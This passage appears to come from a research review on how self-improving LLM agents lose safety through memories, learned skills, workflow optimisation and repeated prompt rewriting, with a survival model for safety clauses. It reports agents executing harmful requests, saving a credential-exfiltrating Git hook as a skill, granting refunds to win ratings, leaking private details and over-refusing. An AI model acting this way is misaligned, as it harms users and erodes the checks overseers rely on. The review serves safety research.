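Shao and colleagues suspected that the agent was relying on its memories uncritically, so they told it to treat them as references, not rules. The added text included the sentence "You must make an independent decision based on the current context." Refusals rose to 66.9 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell to 13.1 per cent. The instruction recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

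Bug reports contain nothing that a safety-trained model would object to, so the writer had no reason to hold back. It could have added that the strategies apply only to legitimate software, but nothing in the tasks suggested that anyone would use them for anything else.

### Refunds and good ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested the memory of AgentNet, a system that stores successful and failed attempts and retrieves the relevant ones. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new query. In one medical case, the history favoured reassuring the patient, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured someone who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply.

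When given histories of what had worked before, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it at the expense of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini most often. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer. The instruction about references lowered the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the results show how the executor behaves, not what a model would save.

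In a separate run, a customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its answers to ten test queries stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. AgentNet saves both successes and failures, so the model had little opportunity to decline to record the refund.

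### Tools that the agents wrote for themselves

A third experiment comes closer to measuring the model that writes the tools. Shao and colleagues gave each of eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent could build a tool, such as a program that unpacks an archive, and in the second it could reuse the tool where security mattered. For example, an archive might contain a file path that leads outside the chosen folder, so unpacking it overwrites a system file. A language model then judged whether the tool itself was flawed or the agent had used a sound tool unsafely.

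The tool was flawed in 6 of 25 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 12 of 25 for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, with the other models in between. With so few cases, the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The failures are omissions, like the missing postcode check in the shop assistant's note. A model can omit a check without any reasoning about whether to include it.

Models can often spot a danger when asked to look for it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to package each project as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, rejecting 7.28 per cent of the samples. When the request also told the model to assess the project's safety and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen refused 69.0 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2.70 to 68.5 per cent. Some of that increase may come from models refusing more projects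 in general, including harmless ones. It still suggests that safety training taught these models to recognize much of the malicious code but not to check for it unprompted.

### A workflow that prefers the fuller answer

Agents can also improve by rearranging the steps they follow. AFlow searches over workflows, which are programs that call a language model one or more times, and uses their results to decide what to try next. Shao and colleagues started AFlow with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran it for 20 rounds on programming exercises. The best workflow asked the model for three separate answers, then had it choose among them.

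With this workflow, refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. For one malicious program, the selection step chose a version that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating this.

The fall in refusals is about what three independent attempts would produce. If each attempt has a 0.363 probability of refusal, and the selecting step always picks an answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, with probability 0.363³, or about 0.048. The attempts can't be fully independent, because the same model is answering the same request, so the close match is partly luck. Adding a safety instruction to the selecting step lowered the share of fulfilled requests only slightly, to 77.5 per cent.

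Even an optimizer that strongly tends to avoid unsafe changes might have built this workflow, because choosing the best of three drafts is a sensible way to write correct code and the design contains no reference to harm.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

Shao and colleagues compared an agent that had memories with one that had none, so their result doesn't show whether any long addition to the prompt would weaken refusals. To test this, Zhao and colleagues let agents collect lessons only from harmless tasks, on simulated websites and in a simulated household, then measured how many harmful requests the agents carried out. As a control, they removed the lessons and added descriptive detail to the system instructions to match the length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that agents with an online memory carried out.

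| Model | Browser: no lessons | Browser: lessons | Browser: padding | Household: no lessons | Household: lessons | Household: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
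| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Padding changed little, so the content of the lessons caused the increase in harm. Some increases were small, such as Claude's five points in the browser, but harm almost always rose. With an offline memory, it rose for all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, on all three benchmarks. With an online memory in the household, it rose early and didn't return to its starting level. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

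Zhao and colleagues attribute the unsafe responses to what they call execution bias. The lessons describe how to complete a task but seldom when to stop, so an agent that reads them is more inclined to act. To check this, the researchers read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and sorted them by cause. In some, the lesson described an action that is harmless in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. In others, it described a generic routine, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. The remaining lessons mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted output.

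Formatting accounted for at most 17 per cent of the browser cases for any model, but for 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases. In the cases due to formatting, the agent had been safe before only because it had failed to complete the harmful task, and the lesson made it more competent. These cases don't show that the agent became more inclined to act, so execution bias explains less of the household result than of the browser result.

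Zhao and colleagues also traced which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output. The lessons kept a strong influence through all the model's layers, while the padding's influence faded in the deeper ones. This is evidence that the model was using the lessons, but it can't show that they overrode a safety rule.

The models that wrote the routines again had nothing harmful to refuse. Any warnings their safety training led them to add about when a routine would be dangerous weren't enough to keep harm from rising.

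### Lessons that contain refusals

In real use, an agent also receives harmful requests, and its memory may keep a record of how it responded. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the stream and manually controlled what the memory kept from them. One version kept only refusals, another kept only successful attempts at the harmful tasks, and the third kept both.

With GPT-4o, a memory of successful harmful attempts made the agent steadily less safe. Both versions of the memory that included refusals largely suppressed the rise in harm, even alongside successful harmful attempts. But agents with refusals in memory completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as over-refusal. Retrieving an example of a refusal apparently makes the agent more likely to refuse harmless requests too.

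This suggests that safety training could protect an agent indirectly. If the model refuses a harmful request and the system stores the refusal, the next executor reads it as an example. But the researchers chose the mixture themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would save its refusals on its own, and a system that learns mainly from successes may well discard them.

### Skills learned from harmful requests

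In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system decide what to save. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent's skill library could change after every block. Each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the library.

In one sequence, a user asks an agent for a Git hook, a small program that runs automatically when somebody works with a code repository. The hook should send local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to the team's server. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard convention. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of a repository. The agent then writes a hook that sends the files to an outside address, but only if it has the saved skill.

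Mao and colleagues combined four agent programs with several methods for writing skills. In all 21 combinations, unsafe skills ended up in the library. In 19, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in a new session, and in 15 it caused harm in that session. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent.

MiniMax-M2.7 was both writer and executor in all 21 combinations, including those that used Claude Code or Codex as the agent program. Unsafe skills appeared in every combination, but because only one model was tested, the result doesn't show how models differ or how Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would behave.

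For OpenClaw, one of the agent programs, Mao and colleagues report that a judge rated 43 per cent of skills unsafe with the AutoSkill method and 32 per cent with EvoSkill. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, so a method that saved one skill per task and copied every harmful procedure would reach about 50 per cent. AutoSkill's figure is close to that, which suggests that it left out few harmful procedures, although the comparison is rough because AutoSkill also merges skills.

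MiniMax may not have recognized many of the procedures as harmful. The judge also scored how legitimate the unsafe steps looked, and AutoSkill's averaged about 4 out of 5, meaning that only a reviewer focused on security would object. When the model acted as executor without any skills, it carried out 44 to 65 per cent of the malicious tasks.

The safety of the skills MiniMax wrote depended heavily on what the method asked it to do. Skills were scored from 1 (safe) to 5 (a mandatory unsafe policy). AutoSkill's averaged 2.5 to 2.7 across the four agent programs, while SkillClaw's averaged 1.1 to 1.8. SkillClaw has the model make one conservative choice among improving a skill, rewriting its description, creating a new one and doing nothing.

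EvoSkill writes skills only from failures, and the experiment counted a malicious task as failed when the agent didn't achieve the harmful goal, so refusals were treated as problems to fix. Users whose requests are refused would often call the task a failure too. With EvoSkill, the share of malicious tasks that the agents completed rose from 44 to 84 per cent in the agent program Hermes and from 44 to 76 per cent in another, OpenClaw. In the new session, 25 to 31 per cent of harmless tasks ended in harm, depending on the agent program. Zhao and colleagues had found that stored refusals make an agent safer, but in their work the memory presented refusals as examples to follow.

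### Deleting only the unsafe instruction

Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each skill when the system writes it. One model call, the critic, marks the unsafe passages. A second call, the deleter, may remove them or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add warnings or checks. The shortened skill replaces the original only if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score. Later, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires any that lead to harm twice.

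The table gives averages for AutoSkill and EvoSkill on OpenClaw. The "utility only" version manages the library in a similar way but receives no information about safety.

| Protection | Skills rated unsafe | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Utility only | 26.1% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve without the deleter | 18.1% | 7.3% | 44.7% |
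| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 19.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The difference between the third and fourth rows shows the effect of deletion alone. The number of new-session tasks with harm fell from 11 to 6 of 150, which could easily be due to chance. All of the improvement came with AutoSkill, where the number fell from 11 to 5 of 75, while with EvoSkill it rose from 0 to 1. The share of skills rated unsafe didn't fall.

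Mao and colleagues also compared 32 skills before and after repair. The critic's risk score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.53 for the 29 AutoSkill skills and 0.40 for the 3 from EvoSkill. Some reduction was certain, because the system keeps a repair only if it lowers the score. The same critic also both marked the passages and scored the result. The deletions evidently removed what the critic flagged, but the evidence that they made the agent safer is weak.

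Most of SafeEvolve's benefit came from other parts of the system. For EvoSkill, even the utility-only version cut harm in the new session from 28 per cent to zero. For AutoSkill, that version did not reduce harm, which went from 14.7 to 16.0 per cent. Selecting skills for usefulness can therefore remove harmful ones, but only when they are not very useful.

### Reading what the models wrote

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for three models that act as personal assistants and keep notes. Each model both writes its notes and acts on them, so the rates don't show which step caused a failure. Kicker's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) doesn't isolate the writing step either, because the researchers supplied the risky updates and gave the repairing model the authorization rules. The notes that Das and colleagues print are more useful because they show what a model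 chose to save.

Some of the notes that agents write for themselves contain no restraint. Kimi K2.5 wrote into its standing instructions, "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source". Grok 4.3 made a permanent rule to include a subscriber's full member ID and group number in every insurance or benefits task. Later, the user asked the assistant to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner and to include her insurance and banking details. The agent with the note included them, while the same model without notes gave a safe answer. One tool removed sensitive details only if the agent using it asked for that, when it should have removed them by default.

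Das and colleagues adjusted the tasks until a model saved something relevant to the intended kind of harm, so these examples don't show how often a model would write such notes in ordinary use.

Other notes kept explicit safeguards, and Das and colleagues observe that Grok's updates did so more often than Kimi's. One of Grok's notes, about handing work to a colleague at the end of each quarter, had a guardrails section and used placeholders instead of employees' names. The agent later used that note to write a template that repeated the guardrails but still let the colleague act beyond her authority. GPT-5.6 Luna often strengthened safety rules for the task at hand but neglected them elsewhere. The models received feedback only on whether they had completed the task, not on safety, so these additions may reflect safety training. Das and colleagues do not report how many there were.

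## How proposal and acceptance rates add up over many generations

An optimizer that preserves a safety clause in nearly every rewrite can still lose it over sixty rewrites, because the small risk in each one adds up.

Let *q* be the chance that a generation's proposal weakens one given clause, whereas *p* counted damage to any clause. With *a* as before, the clause suffers damage in that generation with probability *qa*. If every generation repeats the same gamble independently, the clause survives *G* generations with probability

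S(G) = (1 − qa)^G

Setting S(G) to one half and solving for *G* gives the half-life, the number of generations after which the clause is as likely gone as not:

G½ = ln 2 / −ln(1 − qa) ≈ ln 2 / (qa)

The approximation is good when *qa* is small. Restraint that halves *q* doubles the half-life, which delays the loss but doesn't prevent it unless *q* is zero or lost clauses come back. A long enough delay may still be all a user needs. If the optimizer weakened the clause in one proposal in a thousand and the gate accepted 16 per cent of those, the half-life would be about 4,500 generations, and few prompts will go through that many.

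### Worked numbers

To illustrate, we can set *q* to 8/50, the share of DeepSeek's full rewrites that a judge flagged as eroding a safeguard, and *a* to 7/45, the share of rewrites of the credential rules that the gate accepted in the GEPA runs.

| Rates | Loss per generation | Intact after 8 | Intact after 64 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 8/50, a = 7/45 | 2.5% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 28 generations |
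| q halved | 1.2% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 56 |
| q cut to a third | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 84 |
| q = 8/50, a = 2/42 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 91 |

The third row allows for the judge's mistakes, because So and colleagues read three of the flagged rewrites and found that only one eroded a safeguard. The last row keeps the original *q* and replaces GEPA's gate with a significance test, which accepted 2 of 42 planted deletions that another safeguard masked.

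The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because its rates come from different experiments. Most of the 45 credential rewrites relaxed nothing, and the judge's eight flags were spread across three safeguards, so the 0.20 is closer to the chance that all three are still intact. PROFILE, the account check after login, received five of the flags, so its chance of being intact after 64 generations is 0.37. VERIFY, the comparison with the user's own login, received one, so its chance is 0.82.

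So and colleagues also measured the product *qa* directly, in the loops where they asked DeepSeek for a cheaper agent. Fourteen per cent of its candidates eroded a safeguard that was intact in the parent, and the gate accepted such a candidate in 7.8 per cent of generations. At that rate, the share of prompts that keep all their safety text would halve about every nine generations and fall below 1 per cent after 64. But the 7.8 per cent seems to represent five acceptances in 64 generations, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 17 per cent. It also pools different gates, and each generation had two candidates. For AUTH and VERIFY, the two safeguards that are enough on their own, the rate was 3.1 per cent, which gives a probability of 0.13 that both are intact after 64 generations.

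It is hard to show that *q* is zero. DeepSeek never eroded AUTH, the owner's name in front of each note, in the 200 proposals that could have changed it. But if the true rate were 1.5 per cent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no erosion in 200 proposals. At that rate, and with GEPA's acceptance rate, AUTH would have a half-life of about 300 generations.

### Clauses that come back

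An optimizer may also put a lost clause back. Let *r* be the chance per generation that a missing clause returns, and *x* the chance that the clause is intact. In the long run, losses and returns balance, so that

x · qa = (1 − x) · r, which gives x = r / (r + qa)

With *r* = 0.01 and the original rates, the long-run share is 0.01/0.035, or about 0.29. A prompt that starts with the clause has a 0.36 probability of containing it after 64 generations, compared with 0.20 if deleted clauses never return. Halving *q* now raises the long-run share from 0.29 to 0.45 as well as delaying the loss.

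A restored clause also has to pass the gate. If *u* is the chance that the optimizer proposes the clause again and *b* is the chance that the gate accepts it, then *r* = *ub*. When the clause has no effect on the score, the gate is equally likely to accept its removal and its return, so *a* and *b* cancel and the long-run chance that the clause is present is *u*/(*u* + *q*). That chance depends only on how often the optimizer proposes each change, and a stricter gate slows both changes without altering it.

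If a clause lowers the score, the optimizer accepts removing it more often than restoring it. The table uses the earlier approximation for a batch of 40 tasks, with the two versions' results differing on one task in five. It ignores ties and assumes that the optimizer proposes removing the clause as often as restoring it.

| Score lost to the clause | Gate | Removal passes | Return passes | Long-run share intact |
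|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Greedy | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0 points | Significance test | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 5 points | Greedy | 76% | 24% | 0.24 |
| 5 points | Significance test | 18% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| 20 points | Greedy | over 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.001 |

If the clause lowers the score by 5 points, it returns only when a batch happens to favor it. The significance test keeps the clause longer than the greedy gate does. If the optimizer proposes removal one time in twenty, the clause's half-life is about 79 generations under the test and 18 under the greedy gate. But its long-run share is lower under the test, because once the clause is gone, restoring it lowers the score and so almost never produces convincing evidence of a gain.

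Even a well-written repair can fail at this stage. In the histories where Zhang and colleagues found that selection by old scores did not pick a correct program, *u* was high and *b* was zero. Making the safety text read-only avoids the problem by setting *q* to zero for that text.

### A check against the planted deletions

The loops with planted deletions can be used to check the formula. Each deletion targeted one of four safeguards at random, so *q* starts at 1/4 for each safeguard. The significance test accepted 4 per cent of the deletions. The formula then gives each safeguard a 0.92 chance of surviving eight generations, which leaves 3.7 safeguards on average. So and colleagues' six loops also ended with an average of 3.7.

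For the greedy gate, which accepted 48 per cent of proposals, the formula predicts 1.4 remaining safeguards, but the loops ended with an average of 0.5. The formula is off because it assumes a constant *q*. As safeguards disappear, the program picks each remaining one more often, until it picks the last one every time. Correcting for this gives 0.6. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the acceptance rates come from the same loops.

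The formula can also describe safeguards that back each other up. In these loops, the prompt stays protected as long as either AUTH or VERIFY remains. If the two survive independently, the chance that both are gone is (1 − S(G))². With the significance test's 4 per cent, this comes to 0.6 per cent after 8 generations, 22 per cent after 64 and 75 per cent after 200. The much more detailed simulation by So and colleagues gave 0.3, 19 and 77 per cent. Both sets of figures are calculated, however, and nobody has run the loops for 64 generations.

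### Runs that last longer

No published experiment appears to follow a single safety clause through dozens of prompt rewrites selected on a task score. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists as an open question whether repeated selection for usefulness erodes safety when nobody is attacking the system. It argues that answering this would require a stream of harmless candidates, a fixed set of safety tests, and a record of which candidates the loop kept and rejected.

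The closest published record comes from Stroganov (2026), *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, who let six models rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty prompt. A model drafted a prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, discarded it or declared itself finished. It was told to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever it liked. There was no outside score, so the model relied on its own judgment to decide which prompts to adopt. Most of the 54 runs were limited to 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

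Stroganov tracked four families of words in every version, for honesty, helpfulness, uncertainty and safety, and 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one family that an earlier version had contained. If every rewrite were equally likely to do this, the chance would be about 6 per cent per rewrite, but the models behaved too differently for a common rate to mean much. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o added and removed families at a roughly constant rate while the total stayed level, as the restoration formula describes. The two Claude models mostly removed them. One Sonnet 4.5 run, in which the model was told to make itself happier, ended with "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

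The models also rejected their own drafts at different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72 per cent and stopped after an average of about three versions, while GPT-4o rejected 4 per cent and almost never stopped. Claude's prompts therefore went through far fewer generations in which anything could be lost, but Claude tended to shorten the prompt in those generations.

GPT-4o's long run suggests that *r* can be much higher than 0.01 for some kinds of text. In a typical rewrite, about 30 per cent of the distinct words were new while the length stayed about the same, so an average word would last only two or three versions. Yet the general themes persisted for a hundred versions, presumably because the model wrote them afresh from its training each time. Stroganov has some evidence for this. The final prompts of the five models he could test were closer to the values that the same model stated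 with no prompt than to the values that the other models stated. A general promise to avoid harm could return in this way, but a model would probably not reinvent the furniture shop's postcode rule once it had gone from the text.

Stroganov's record is a weak test of either formula. He gives no separate loss rate for safety words, and he matched parts of words, so a prompt about "resilient harmony" counts as mentioning harm because "harmony" contains "harm". He also tracked text, not behavior. Zhao and colleagues tracked behavior instead, for up to 800 steps, but their agents were adding notes, so no clause disappeared.

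### Assumptions most likely to fail

The formulas assume that *q* and *a* stay constant and are the same for every clause. Evidence from compaction, in which an agent replaces its long history with a short summary to save space, suggests that they differ between clauses. Compaction is a rewrite with no gate, so *a* is 1. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent clearing out an inbox was told not to act until instructed, and that order survived a single compaction in only 25 of 100 sessions.

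The kind of rule, the summarizing model and the length of the summary also matter. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026; not the Chen of *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*) gave agents rules, summarized their histories once, and then asked for something the rules forbade. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Part of that gap exists because the model acting on the summary often refuses to violate such norms even without a rule. Agents broke the company rules in 7 to 13 per cent of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, whichever model acted on them, and in 33 to 93 per cent when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88 to 23 per cent.

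When clauses differ in their risk of loss, the formula with an average rate underestimates how many survive over many generations. Suppose that half the clauses in a prompt have a 5 per cent chance of loss per generation and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. After 64 generations, 49 per cent of the clauses remain, but the formula with the average rate gives 19 per cent. The high-risk clauses disappear early, so the overall rate of loss falls over time even if no clause becomes safer.

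Something like this happens in the instruction files that programmers keep for coding agents. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through successive versions of such files in public code repositories and found that instructions become less likely to be deleted as they age. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study by Chakrabarti of 1,867 repositories, which found the same pattern and also found that the files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes. But these files contain few safety rules, and no gate compares the scores of different versions.

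In DeepSeek's loops, too, most of the accepted edits that relaxed a check came early, with four of the seven in the first of eight generations. Once an edit had relaxed the account check, there was probably less to gain from further cuts. Seven edits are too few to show that the rate fell, but a constant rate would usually have spread them more evenly.

The generations aren't independent either. Each one starts from the text the last one left, so an earlier weakening can make a later deletion easier. The loops in So and colleagues' study also drew their batches from the same pool of 60 ordinary tasks, so a deletion that happened to suit those tasks had several chances to benefit from them. The formula leaves out the possibility that a lucky acceptance becomes more likely on the second attempt.

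Estimating the survival of each clause separately understates the risk to the whole prompt, for two reasons. First, if a prompt has ten clauses, each with a half-life of 84 generations, there is an even chance that at least one will be damaged within about eight generations. Second, some rewrites remove many clauses together. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* excluded 84,233 deletions from rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions at once. Those rewrites resemble GEPA's full rewrites or a compaction more than the small edits used to estimate the falling deletion rate. One such rewrite can undo a hundred generations of careful editing, and a rate estimated from small edits would not predict it.

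Finally, the formulas assume that the optimizer gets no evidence of harm. If losing a clause caused visible damage in the next batch, the optimizer could respond, as Claude did after receiving Gallego's warnings that a step had been dangerous, and *r* would rise. The size of the rise depends on how often the harm appears. If one furniture customer in ten thousand is a thief, a batch of 40 tickets contains one about 0.4 per cent of the time. Even if the optimizer restored the postcode rule as soon as it saw a theft, and the gate always accepted the change, the first theft would take an average of 250 generations to appear.
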